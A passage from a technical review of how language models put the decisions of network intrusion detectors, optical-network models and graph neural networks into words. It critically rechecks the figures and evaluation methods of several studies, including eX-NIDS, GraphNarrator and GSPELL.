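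The sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The second bracket is the effect of adding both features, minus the effects of adding each one alone. For that detector's features A (many small packets) and B (long duration), this bracket is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.40. The 2 in the first bracket halves that value because the pair appears twice in the table, once in each feature's row.

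| | A | B | C | Row total (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number on the diagonal is a main effect, which is the feature's SHAP value minus its interactions. A language model given only the row totals can write that many small packets contributed most. If it is also given the rest of the table, it can add that half of the 0.80 arises because the two features occur together.

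The table can also cause new mistakes. A language model may take 0.20 for the whole interaction, or add the interaction to the SHAP values and count it twice, so the prompt should explain the halving just as it explains the signs. The table's size is another limit. The 12 optical features form 66 pairs, and the prompts in the study stayed below 1,500 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. For a detector with 43 fields, which form 903 pairs, a program would first need to select the largest interactions.

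### When a sign contradicts expectations

When a feature seems to reduce errors although domain knowledge suggests otherwise, the optical prompt's rule on interactions requires the language model to look for the cause in the interaction values and revise its conclusion. This can produce a better explanation, but it can also hide a fault in the decision model.

Suppose that, for a path with 13 spans, two models each assign the number of spans a SHAP value of −0.0005. An engineer would expect that many spans to raise the error rate.

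| | Main effect of 13 spans | Sum of interactions | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +0.0004 | −0.0009 | −0.0005 |
| Second model | −0.0004 | −0.0001 | −0.0005 |

The first model has learned that many spans raise the error rate, but that a low modulation order more than offsets this on this path. The rule leads to the right explanation here, and a text without interaction values would have puzzled the engineer. The second model learned from the records of an operator who set up long paths only where the signal was exceptionally good, so it wrongly treats many spans as a good sign in themselves. The language model has 66 pairs to choose from and will probably still find an interaction to cite, and a revised conclusion would reassure the engineer about a model that needs repair.

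A program can tell these cases apart by subtracting the interactions from the SHAP value to get the main effect. If the main effect has the expected sign and the interactions reverse it, the text can name the interaction. If the main effect has the wrong sign, the text should state that the decision model associates many spans with fewer errors and that this contradicts optical engineering. Rezaei and colleagues intend their explanations partly to help an engineer decide whether a surprising rejection reflects a subtle pattern or an error in the model, and the surprising sign is the most important thing to report for that purpose.

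### What the two experts found

Rezaei and colleagues compared their prompt with a plain one that listed the SHAP values without interactions and asked for a short explanation of the most important features. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 40 texts with each prompt. Two senior researchers rated the texts independently and in random order, without knowing which prompt produced each text. They judged correctness, meaning that the text matched the SHAP explanation, and scope, meaning that it concentrated on the most important parts. They also rated usefulness from 0 to 5, based on how much the text helped the expert understand the model.

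| Measure | Plain prompt | Structured prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Agreement on correctness | 93% | 95% |
| Scope | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Agreement on scope | 83% | 90% |
| Usefulness | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two experts rated the correctness of 40 texts per prompt, giving 80 ratings for each prompt. The percentages correspond to 77 favourable ratings for the plain prompt and 78 for the structured one, a difference of one rating. The agreement figures correspond to disagreements on three texts for the plain prompt and two for the structured one. These equal the numbers of unfavourable ratings, so the experts never both marked the same text as wrong.

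A sample text from the plain prompt casts some doubt on how strict the ratings were. It describes the path with six spans, where the number of spans has a SHAP value of −0.0033. The text gives this value correctly but then states that more spans tend to reduce errors, when they tend to increase them. If this text was among the 40, at least one expert accepted it as correct. Checking every sentence would probably have given a score below 96.3 per cent. The experts judged the texts against the SHAP explanations, so even a perfect score would not show that the texts were faithful to the model.

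The scope percentages correspond to nine unfavourable ratings out of 80 for the plain prompt and four out of 80 for the structured one. If all 160 ratings were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. According to the paper, scope counted only when the expert had judged the text correct. But the percentages fit totals of 80 for both prompts, so texts judged wrong may also have counted against scope.

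The evidence for usefulness is stronger. The structured prompt's average rating was 4.38, which is 0.61 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, higher than the plain prompt's. Rezaei and colleagues call this an improvement of 12.2 per cent, which is 0.61 divided by the five points of the scale. Relative to the plain prompt's score, the gain is 16 per cent. The structured prompt still failed in some cases. Its ratings had a standard deviation of at least 1.4, which is possible with an average of 4.38 only if a few of them were close to 0.

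The study cannot show that interaction values caused the gain, because the structured prompt also added the task list, the request for advice and the fixed layout. Advice alone could make a text seem more useful. Testing the structured prompt without interaction values would have helped separate these effects. The fixed layout may also have let the raters recognize which prompt produced each text, despite the random order. Both raters had long experience with explanation methods for optical networks, but the system is meant for engineers without that background.

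### Earlier systems and their tests

The biggest improvement on the optical task seems to have come from better language models. In Ayoub and colleagues' earlier study, experts judged only 61.8 per cent of the texts from ChatGPT (version 3.5, according to Rezaei and colleagues) correct, although the prompt explained the signs. Rezaei and colleagues reached 96.3 per cent with a plain prompt and no interaction values. The comparison is rough because different experts may have applied different standards, but the gap is far larger than any difference between the two later prompts.

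Ayoub and colleagues also tried self-reflection, in which they asked ChatGPT to criticise and improve its own text. Correctness rose only to 65.2 per cent. When the experts judged a text correct, they nearly always found that it concentrated on the right features, with scope at 96.8 per cent for the direct prompt and almost 99 per cent with self-reflection. Self-reflection received the two lowest usefulness ratings because some of its texts were longer and more detailed than the experts wanted.

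Mekrache and colleagues built a controller whose decision model predicts whether an application will respond too slowly. SHAP scores the influence of processor and memory on the prediction, and the language model Llama 2 then writes an explanation with a recommendation, such as raising the memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes. If the operator has switched on automatic control, the system uses a second prompt to extract the new limits from the text and then applies them, so an error in the text can change the network. The researchers split the work between two prompts because a single prompt led to more errors.

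To test the recommendations, Mekrache and colleagues gave the language models 100 cases with random SHAP values. An answer counted as correct if it was in the right format and raised the limit of every resource with a negative value. The largest version of Llama 2 succeeded in 89 cases and GPT-4 in 91. Llama 2 overlooked a resource with a negative value six times. But the scoring did not penalise unnecessary increases, so a program that always raised both limits would have scored 100 without using the SHAP values. The live test did not depend on the explanations being right either, since response times were similar when a fixed rule replaced the language model, and even when the controller used no attribution and raised both limits.

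Mekrache and colleagues measured how similar the models' explanations were to texts written by ten experts. Llama 2 scored 0.74 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, and the weakest model scored 0.61. The researchers concluded from Llama 2's highest scores that its explanations were trustworthy, but similarity to expert texts is not enough to show this. An explanation that names the processor as the cause when the expert named memory can match almost every other word of the expert's text and still lead the system to raise the wrong limit.

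*HuntGPT* (Ali and Kostakos, 2023) applies the same idea to intrusion detection. Its dashboard combines a random forest with SHAP and LIME, and passes the detected flow and the factors behind the prediction to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes an explanation. An analyst can then ask follow-up questions, such as how to prevent such an attack. The random forest was trained on KDD99, a dataset from 1999, so its alarms provide little information about current traffic.

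The evaluation tested the language model's general knowledge and how hard its explanations are to read. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 59 of 75 practice questions for security exams. Most of the readability formulas put its explanations at the level of a university graduate. Neither test compared an explanation with the SHAP values, so an explanation could reverse the sign of every value without changing the results. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how often generated text in security work contains unsupported claims and how it changes investigation time.

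In *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat explanation as one of four roles for a language model, alongside processing data, detecting attacks and coordinating other tools. They expect language models to show analysts both what a system flagged and why.

### Comparing language models with an automatic judge

The optical group later returned to the task to find out how large the language model needs to be. In *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Seven hundred texts were too many for experts to rate, so another language model rated most of them. To choose that model, the researchers had four experts rate 40 texts by DeepSeek-R1 and compared the experts' ratings with those of several candidates.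 Prometheus 7B, a model designed for evaluation, agreed with the experts most closely.

Prometheus gave most of the seven models nearly perfect scores for correctness and scope, and the models differed mainly in usefulness. This may mean that even small language models can now put a SHAP table into words reliably. But Prometheus may simply be lenient, and the way the researchers chose it as the judge doesn't rule this out. In the 2025 study, experts had accepted almost every text by the same version of DeepSeek-R1. If they did so again, a judge that rates every text "correct" would match their ratings almost perfectly but miss the mistakes of weaker models.

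The final ranking combines quality with size:

score = 100 × (0.7 × quality + 0.3 × efficiency)

The quality and efficiency terms both run from 0 to 1 across the models compared, and smaller models have higher efficiency. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters came first with about 78 points, slightly ahead of larger models and about 35 points ahead of two models with 4 billion parameters. But the paper's formula gives a model with 12 billion parameters an efficiency of only 0.08, which adds 2.5 points to its score. Even with perfect quality it could not score above 72.5, so the published result does not follow from the published formula and weights.

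An operator choosing a language model for this task would learn more if the judge were first tested on deliberate mistakes. The researchers could reverse a sign or swap two features in some of the 40 texts, and reject any judge that misses these errors.

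## Having a language model explain an alert from the flow record alone

Computing an attribution usually requires running the decision model many times on altered inputs, which an operator may be unable to do with a detector bought as a closed product. A simpler design omits the attribution and gives a language model the flow record and the detector's label of "malicious". The language model then writes an explanation from its general knowledge of networks and attacks.

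In 2023, ChatNIDS, which the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) lists among the early systems, put alerts into everyday language for non-experts. In *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose language models were hardly better than chance at detecting attacks, but saw promise in their explanations. Llama 3 copied values correctly from the records and recognised a DNS query, which asks for the address behind a domain name. But it placed the sender's Japanese address in China and the receiver's address, which belonged to an Australian university, in the United States. For another flow, it mistook protocol number 139, the Host Identity Protocol, for NetBIOS, which uses port 139.

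The researchers also marked Llama 3 wrong for reading application protocol 7 as web traffic, and gave the Internet Printing Protocol as the right answer. Llama 3 was probably right and the expert grading wrong, because the port 80 web request from the first section also has protocol number 7.

### Two detectors, one explanation

Suppose two invented detectors both flag that web request. The first raises an alarm because the recorded duration exceeds an hour. The second does so because the packets arrived with a time to live of 63, a shortcut like the one in the netUnicorn case. The prompt is the same for both, character for character, so the language model cannot write one explanation for the first detector and a different one for the second. For any detector that flags the flow,

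P(text | record, label, detector) = P(text | record, label)

The wording may vary from run to run, but the variation is random and unrelated to the detector. The text is therefore a reconstruction of why someone might call this flow malicious.

A reconstruction can match the detector's reason by chance. GPT-4's text about the web request begins with the long duration and never mentions the time to live, so it would fit the first detector but miss the second one's only reason. The text's eight points name 15 of the record's 43 fields. About a third of the time, 15 fields picked at random would include the one that mattered, so a match is weak evidence that the text explains the detector.

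Some systems give the language model more of the detector's output. The prompt in *XG-NID* (2024) opens with the predicted type of attack, and *From Detection to Response* (2026) adds a confidence score and a priority level. The language model is then less likely to write about, for example, data theft when the detector predicted a flood of requests. But two detectors can also reach the same class and confidence for different reasons, and they would again get the same explanation.

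### What eX-NIDS adds to the prompt

The most detailed test of the design is eX-NIDS, in which Houssel and colleagues compared two prompts. The basic one contains the flow record and asks for "an explanation detailing why it is considered malicious", with specific values as support. The augmented one appends three kinds of information:

- a definition of every field in the record, including its unit
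- the names of the protocols that the record gives only as numbers, such as UDP for 17
- the location of the IP addresses, reports of past attacks from them, and earlier connections between the two machines

A program looks these facts up in ordinary databases, so the language model does not have to recall them. This addresses the kind of mistake Llama 3 made about countries and protocol numbers. The average prompt grows from 461 to 2,308 tokens.

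None of the added information comes from the detector. The paper names no detector for its evaluation, which used 50 malicious flows from a public dataset, so the word "malicious" in the prompt apparently came from the dataset's labels.

On a local machine, Llama 3 took an average of 6 seconds per explanation with the augmented prompt and 4 with the basic one. A centre that explained 10,000 alerts a day one after another would need almost 17 hours with the augmented prompt. The paper's estimated cost for GPT-4 is $5.75 per thousand explanations with the basic prompt and $10.37 with the augmented one. The second estimate should be $11.39 based on the paper's token counts and prices, because it was calculated from the shorter answers that the basic prompt produces.

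### How the experts scored the texts

GPT-4 and Llama 3, this time with 70 billion parameters, each explained the 50 flows with both prompts. Two experts then assessed the texts by hand on three measures. An explanation is correct if all its arguments are valid interpretations of the traffic. Citing a high time to live as a reason for the alert makes it incorrect, because this value only reflects how many routers the packets crossed. An explanation has feature consistency if it uses the fields of the record according to their definitions, and factual consistency if it contains no invented or miscalculated details.

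| Model and prompt | Correctness | Feature consistency | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, augmented | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3, basic | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3, augmented | 36% | 100% | 90% |

The paper's text gives Llama 3's gain in factual consistency as 38 points, but the figures in its results table differ by 48.

The lookups clearly reduced misread fields and invented details, but their effect on the arguments is less certain. GPT-4's correct texts rose from 20 to 40, too large a gain to attribute to chance. Llama 3's rose from 13 to 18, which could easily be chance. Houssel and colleagues say Llama 3 scored low partly because it failed to use the list of earlier connections.

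Both prompts also omit what is normal on this network, though words such as "long", "high" and "unusual" make sense only relative to normal traffic. The optical prompt in the previous section included both the path's number of spans and the smallest number in the data. A program could likewise add the typical duration and size of web connections on the same network to these prompts.

The experts judged each measure separately and assumed that the text met the other two, so a text with an invented value could still count as correct. The paper does not report how many texts passed all three. Depending on how far the failures overlapped, the number must be between 36 and 40 out of 50 for GPT-4 with the augmented prompt, and between 13 and 18 for Llama 3. The paper also gives no figure for agreement between the experts and does not mention hiding the prompt from them. Hiding it would have been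 difficult, since only the augmented texts can cite a sender's history.

Houssel and colleagues chose only malicious flows, 50 in all, because these matter most in industry, but analysts mostly see false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large organisation, where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Houssel and colleagues told the language model that each flow was malicious and asked why, so it would probably give reasons to suspect harmless traffic too. There is a hint of this in the 2024 study, where Llama 3 cited unusual ports and large transfers as signs of an attack in harmless flows. Reading eight reasons for suspicion may make an analyst slower to dismiss a false alarm.

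The correctness measure assesses a form of domain correctness, and the two consistency measures compare the text with the record. None of the three involves the detector, so even perfect scores would not show why it raised the alert.

### The sample flow, claim by claim

The paper prints both of GPT-4's explanations of the web request. Most of the arguments in both fail when checked against the record, though the paper presents the augmented explanation as more accurate and as showing a proper understanding of what the fields mean. The checks in the right-hand column below are based on the record, the definitions of its fields and common facts about the protocols, and are not from the paper.

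| Recorded value | GPT-4's interpretation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of 4,294,920 ms | Data theft or remote control (basic); lasting unauthorised access (augmented) | Both directions have a duration of 47 ms |
| TCP flags of 27 | Firewall evasion or a flood (basic); scanning (augmented) | Normal for a complete connection |
| 200,000 and 400,000 bits per second | High, possible data theft (both) | Under half a megabit per second, and 3,653 bytes in all |
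| Largest packet of 987 bytes | Could carry an attack (basic); scanning (augmented) | Well below the usual limit of 1,500 |
| 17 packets of at most 128 bytes | Scanning (augmented) | Opening, confirming and closing a connection all take small packets |
| Time to live of 63 | Direct attack or scan (augmented) | Many systems start at 64, so the packets probably crossed one router |

Another flow in the paper supports the first section's conclusion that the 72 minutes are a storage error. Its recorded duration is 4,294,964 milliseconds, which is 3 milliseconds below the point at which the counter returns to zero. The sample flow's duration is 47 milliseconds below it. Two real connections are very unlikely to have both ended within 50 milliseconds of that limit.

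To illustrate factual consistency, the paper gives the example of a language model that wrongly converts the other flow's duration to 43 minutes, when the "actual" duration is 71 minutes. A correct conversion of a false value therefore scores well on this measure. GPT-4's augmented text correctly converts the sample flow's duration but then contradicts itself. One point describes a large amount of data sent in a short period, and the next describes a connection that lasted over 71 minutes.

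Adding definitions to the prompt corrected only part of GPT-4's misreading of the flags. *An Update to the tcpControlBits IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Information Element* (Boucadair, 2024), an internet standard, defines the field as cumulative, as does the *Dataset Card for NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2*, which describes the test data. With the augmented prompt, which includes definitions, GPT-4 correctly attributed the flags to the flow rather than to a single packet. It added that they normally belong to separate stages of a connection, yet it still called the combination unusual. Both of GPT-4's explanations also leave out PSH, although SYN, ACK and FIN add up to only 19.

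The basic text's remaining points are no better. It says the high source port could be a way around a firewall, but the paper lists the same claim about another flow as an example of misinterpretation. It describes a TCP window of about 26,800 bytes as high, although the field can hold values up to 65,535. It also suggests that the packets were large, because so few carried the data, but they averaged only 113 bytes in one direction and 241 in the other.

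*CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's public documentation of the original dataset, lists this pair of addresses for a single attack, on 16 February 2018 between 13:45 and 14:19. The attack tool was Hulk, which overloads a web server with requests. The attack lasted 34 minutes, less than half the recorded duration of this one connection.

Each request in such a flood can look ordinary, because the damage comes from the number of requests. This explains why GPT-4 found little in the record that was really suspicious. The basic text mentions a flood of connection requests once, in its point about the flags, but concludes that data theft or remote control is likely. The augmented text concludes that someone was scouting the network or trying to gain access. It notes that the same machine had connected to the same server before, which is the best clue in either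 text, but the prompt listed only five earlier connections. A count of requests per minute would have revealed the flood.

The augmented text should fail under the paper's rule that every argument must be correct, but the paper does not report how the experts scored it. If they accepted similar arguments in other texts, the 80 per cent figure is too high.

The scores may also be out of date. Houssel and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. A current model's explanation may well point out that the durations conflict and treat the flags as cumulative, which would improve domain correctness. But a better language model would still lack the detector's reason, because the prompt does not contain it.

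### What context does for an analyst

The main argument for the design is that analysts often need facts the detector never used. Houssel and colleagues point out that an attribution covers only the detector's input features, while a sender's known history of attacks can matter even if it didn't affect the score. The design also works with any detector, including one the operator can't examine. And analysts already use language models in a similar way. Ndichu and colleagues describe a ten-month study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who put 3,090 questions to GPT-4. The analysts mostly wanted help making sense of what they saw, and the largest group of questions, 31 per cent, was about understanding, analysing or writing commands.

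In *PAIEL*, presented in February 2026, Kaneko, Okada and colleagues tested this kind of help with security analysts who work on industrial control systems. Their system explains a single network packet instead of a flow record, and mainly handles BACnet, a protocol for controlling building equipment. A program looks up the description of the requested operation in a database made from the protocol's specification. It also finds and shortens related passages in the specification documents. The language model Mixtral then writes the explanation.

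One packet writes to a file, and its "Record Data" field has the value 12. Mixtral explained that the data was 12 bytes long when it lacked the specification, but correctly explained that 12 was the data to be written when it had the specification. The analyst needs to know what the value means, regardless of why the detector raised the alarm.

Seven analysts tried PAIEL and plain Mixtral on their own packet files and rated both from 1 to 5.

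| Rated item | Plain Mixtral | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Faster understanding of the impact | 3.86 | 4.57 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Readability | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Telling normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

With only seven people, the small differences mean little, but the analysts clearly preferred the version with context and felt that it saved time. The context did not help them tell normal traffic from abnormal. A specification defines what an operation does, but not whether anyone should have carried it out at that moment. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated texts about 19 captures from a real building network. PAIEL's explanations were more relevant than plain Mixtral's (3.82 versus 3.18) but no more accurate overall (4.84 versus 4.86).

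Kaneko and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" of 0.876 for the BACnet texts, meaning the share of statements in a text that the retrieved material supports, as judged by GPT-4o. This measures faithfulness to the prompt rather than to the system that raised the alert. A sentence copied from the specification would score perfectly even if it had nothing to do with the alert. This difference is easy to lose when describing the work. Ndichu and colleagues, for example, describe PAIEL as putting feature attributions into language for analysts, but PAIEL receives no attributions.

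### How to label the text

An analyst who sees an explanation written from the flow record alone under the heading "Why this alert was raised" will read it as the detector's reason. The heading should instead describe the text as background on the traffic, and the program should add a fixed note that the detector's reason is not available, because a language model might omit or reword the note.

The question in the prompt should change too. Asking why a flow is malicious rules out the answer that the record does not show it. A better prompt would ask what the traffic appears to be, which facts count for and against an attack, and what the analyst should check next. A program can also decode the flags and compare the duration fields before the language model sees them. For the sample flow, the result could read:

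> The detector classified this connection as malicious, but its reason is not available. The following background on the traffic was written without access to the detector. A client sent 1,247 bytes to a web server and received 2,406 in about 47 milliseconds. The connection opened and closed normally. The recorded duration of 72 minutes conflicts with the other fields and is probably an error. The same client had connected to this server before. This record alone does not distinguish the connection from an ordinary web request. A useful next check would be how many requests the client sent in the same minute.

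This text contains less information than either of GPT-4's explanations, but every statement in it comes from the record or the list of earlier connections, and its last sentence would lead the analyst to the flood.

Looked-up facts also need a source and a date. GPT-4's augmented text begins with a report that the sender's address had a history of SSH brute-force attacks, which guess passwords for remote logins. The address belonged to a machine on Amazon's cloud, where an address can pass from one customer to another, and the researchers ran their test more than five years after the traffic was recorded. In the original experiment, the SSH attack came from a different machine, so the report probably concerns another user of the same address. The sender was a real attacker in this case, but an analyst who saw a date on the report would have known to treat it with caution.

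Someone looking for a fault in the detector or deciding whether to override it needs the detector's actual reason, which a label does not give. Attributions and surrogate trees come closer, but *IDSForge* (2026) notes that explanations fitted to a finished detector may disagree with it on some flows. It proposes a system that learns readable ranges for normal traffic, such as an average packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, and uses them as the detector. Each alert then lists the ranges the flow violated, and a template or a language model can put this list into words.

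## Explaining decisions made on graphs of nodes and links

The web flood in the previous section does not show in a single flow record, but it would show in a graph where each machine is a node and each connection is a link. One client would have a very large number of links to the same server. Graph neural networks make decisions on this kind of data. Their decision about a node depends on its neighbours and the links between them, so an explanation has to describe the graph's structure as well as feature values.

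### Message passing

A graph neural network gives each node a vector, a list of numbers that at first describes only that node. In each round of message passing, every node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours:

new vector = update(own vector, aggregate(neighbours' vectors))

Training determines both functions. In an invented network of three machines, A has exchanged traffic with B, and B with C. Each machine's vector is a single number, its count of failed connections. In each round, a machine's new number is the average of its current number and the mean of its neighbours' numbers.

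| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| After one round | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The model flags any machine that ends with 1 or more. It flags A, although A had no failed connections and never exchanged traffic with C. The whole value of 1 started at C and reached A through B. An attribution table for all three machines would name C's failed connections, but it would not show how they came to affect A. A useful text includes the path:

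> The model flagged machine A because machine C had 8 failed connections. A and C have no direct link, but both have exchanged traffic with B. If either link to B were missing, the model would not have flagged A.

A trained model uses longer vectors and far more nodes, so a program has to search for the path. *GNNExplainer* (2019) describes a method for finding the pathways and node features that matter most to a prediction, without changing or retraining the model. The result is a subgraph, a piece of the original graph, which a language model can describe in words.

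The language model may add its own reasons. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) quotes a narrative about a sports player from one such system, GraphXAIN. According to the narrative, the player's height of 200.6 centimetres may help with "adaptability across positions". An explainer can report that height mattered to the graph model, but the point about adaptability must come from the language model.

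### How GraphNarrator produces a text

*GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains decisions made on graphs whose nodes carry text, such as research papers linked by citations. The model being explained converts each node's text into a vector, then runs two rounds of message passing to assign the node to a category.

An attribution method first scores every word in the classified node and its neighbourhood. A program then turns these scores into a "saliency paragraph". The program starts at the classified node and works outwards, dropping nodes without any important words. Each remaining node becomes a section, and the nodes reached through it become subsections. Extra sentences record links between different branches. Every word keeps its score in brackets, as in "noisy(8.96) sensor(6.27)".

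GPT-4o mini writes first explanations from these paragraphs, and a smaller language model, Gemma 2, helps to score them on three measures:

- faithfulness to important inputs = log [ P(hidden words | rest of graph, text) / P(hidden words | rest of graph) ]
- faithfulness to the prediction = log [ P(label | text) / P(label) ]
- brevity = length of text / length of graph text

For the first measure, a program hides the most important words in the graph, and Gemma estimates how likely those words are with and without the explanation. For example, if the explanation raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.08, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The second measure is higher when Gemma can predict the category from the explanation after the program has removed the category's name. For the brevity measure, a lower value is better.

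Pan and colleagues keep explanations that rank in the top half on all three measures. They retrain GPT-4o mini on 50 of these, have it write new ones and repeat this for 5 to 10 rounds, depending on the dataset. Finally, they train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the best explanations. This model writes the texts that users see, and it receives the graph and the predicted category but no importance scores.

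At that point the design resembles the one in the previous section, where the language model had only the record and the label. But Llama was trained on texts written with importance scores, so it may have learned which words this particular graph model tends to rely on, though the tests have to establish whether it did.

### What the GraphNarrator results show

The tests used two citation networks, Cora and DBLP, and a network of history books that Amazon customers often bought or viewed together. SMV, one of the methods compared, has GPT-4o describe an importance map. Plain GPT-4o and untrained Llama received only the graph and the prediction. In the table, "label" is the share of predictions that could be inferred from the text, and "words" is the gain in predicting the most important 10 per cent of words.

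| Method | Label: DBLP | Label: Cora | Label: books | Words: DBLP | Words: Cora | Words: books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.139 | 0.335 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.142 | 0.414 | 0.456 |
| SMV | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.139 | 0.359 | 0.441 |
| GraphNarrator | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.155 | 0.418 | 0.533 |

GraphNarrator has the best score in every column and wrote the shortest texts. SMV scored below plain GPT-4o on the measure of how well a text names important words, even though SMV had the importance map. On Cora, GPT-4o almost matched GraphNarrator without any information from inside the graph model. A version of GraphNarrator without importance scores also did nearly as well on Cora, with the same 0.97 for the label and 0.402 for the words.

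This is probably because the important words in a paper on reinforcement learning are mostly ones any reader would expect, such as "reward" and "agent", so a language model can guess them from the topic. The measures would distinguish a faithful explanation from a good guess only where the graph model relies on something unexpected, and average scores give little information about those cases.

Another weakness of the label scores is that the sample explanations begin by naming the predicted category, and Pan and colleagues describe removing that name for the training score but not for the test.

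Three annotators also rated the texts from 1 to 7. GraphNarrator's clearest advantage was in conveying the graph's structure, where it averaged 5.3 across the three datasets, compared with about 4.1 for GPT-4o. Its texts describe the neighbourhood node by node, with indented numbering, so readers can see which neighbour each point is about. A program could apply the same layout to any other text about a graph.

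In one sample, the graph model put a book about Cambodia under "Europe", although "Asia" was available. In GraphNarrator's explanation, the word "cambodia" may point to colonial history, and "ancient" and "civilizations", from a neighbour about the Khmer, could connect to European interests. The explanation also includes the words "english" and "french", which may well have led the model to choose "Europe", but an engineer could not pick them out because nearly everything in the neighbourhood is presented as support. The prompt asks for an explanation that "justifies the classification result", which leaves the language model no room to report that most of the evidence points elsewhere.

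### How GSPELL uses the graph model's vectors

In *From Nodes to Narratives*, Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) object to explanations written only from the input and the prediction, for the reason the two detectors in the previous section illustrate. Their system, GSPELL, tries to solve the problem by giving the language model the graph model's internal vectors.

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector before processing it. GSPELL trains a small neural network, the projector, to turn a node's vector from the graph model into five vectors of the kind the language model uses. One of the two training terms pulls the average of the five towards the language model's vector for the node's text, and the other keeps nodes close together if the graph model treats them as similar. The graph model and the language model stay unchanged.

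The prompt gives the predicted category in words, then the projected vectors for the node and its neighbours. For each neighbour, the language model writes a sentence about it and a "yes" or "no" for whether the neighbour supports the category. The neighbours marked "yes" form the explanation's subgraph.

A variant called GSPELL+ adds a second projector and a third training term. The projector maps the five vectors back to a list of category scores, and the new term makes this list more similar to the graph model's output for the same node than to its outputs for other nodes. The projected vectors therefore have to carry information about the prediction.

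### Whether the vectors make the text more faithful

The three-machine example gives a reason to doubt this. A's final vector is 1, and one cannot tell from that number that it came from C or passed through B. A node's final vector holds the result of message passing but not its steps. The added term in GSPELL+ strengthens the link to the prediction, which the prompt already states. It can make the text more consistent with the label without revealing why the graph model chose it.

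The projected vectors can also lead to false details. In a sample about an Amazon product, the language model describes a neighbour as possibly a yoga mat, on the grounds that it mentions "workout" and "stretching". The printed prompt has projected vectors instead of keywords, so the language model apparently inferred these words and then cited them as if they were in the prompt.

Baghershahi and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on the subgraphs, giving the graph model only the nodes that the text cites as support. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same, with the average number of nodes in brackets. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science. The plain language model received the nodes' words instead of projected vectors.

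| Nodes kept | Amazon | Cora | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classified node alone | 67.8% (1) | 77.5% (1) | 72.3% (1) |
| Random half of the neighbourhood | 91.0% (7.3) | 93.7% (18.7) | 93.3% (995) |
| Chosen by the plain language model | 86.0% (4.9) | 94.5% (3.3) | 91.4% (21.2) |
| Chosen by GSPELL | 91.1% (4.3) | 86.5% (2.1) | 86.5% (12.8) |
| Chosen by GSPELL+ | 92.0% (4.2) | 85.8% (2.1) | 86.3% (12.4) |

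The plain language model did better than GSPELL on Cora and WikiCS, though with larger subgraphs, which make the test easier to pass. GSPELL did better on Amazon, with slightly fewer nodes. But in six further tests on the Amazon data, two with other types of graph model and four with other language models, the plain version always kept more predictions, again with larger subgraphs. GSPELL+ made hardly any difference. A fourth dataset, of fact-checked political statements, cannot show which method is better, because keeping only the classified node always preserved the prediction.

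On Amazon, GSPELL kept 92.0 per cent of predictions with one projected vector per node but 82.5 per cent with 50, and with 50 it no longer cited any neighbours. More vectors should have helped if they carried the graph model's reasons. Baghershahi and colleagues attribute these results to noise from the extra vectors.

The results of removing nodes are more favourable. Deleting the supporting nodes that GSPELL cited lowered the graph model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on Amazon, 5.8 on Cora and 4.2 on WikiCS. Deleting the same number of random nodes lowered it by 4.8, 1.2 and 0 points, so GSPELL finds nodes that matter more than average. The paper gives no such figures for the plain language model, so this advantage may not come from the vectors.

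GSPELL also lists neighbours that count against the category, and removing those should not lower accuracy. Removing them lowered it by 3.0 points on Amazon, 7.8 on Cora and 4.7 on WikiCS. On Cora and WikiCS, the supposed counter-evidence therefore mattered more to correct predictions than the supposed support did. Baghershahi and colleagues consider these drops small and take them as confirmation. The opposing groups may have been larger than the supporting ones, which would explain part of the effect. Even so, the figures hardly show that the language model correctly identifies which way a neighbour influenced the decision.

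These tests all check the list of nodes and not the sentences, so they would not catch an error in a detail such as the yoga mat. The most direct test would check whether GSPELL cites different neighbours for two graph models that give the same labels for different reasons. The paper makes this argument against other methods but does not report such a test of its own. It acknowledges that the text does not trace the graph model's computation and may miss the true causes of a prediction.

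### Graph models that explain themselves

Some graph models produce an explanation as part of the decision. In a common design, an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier decides from that subgraph alone. This seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

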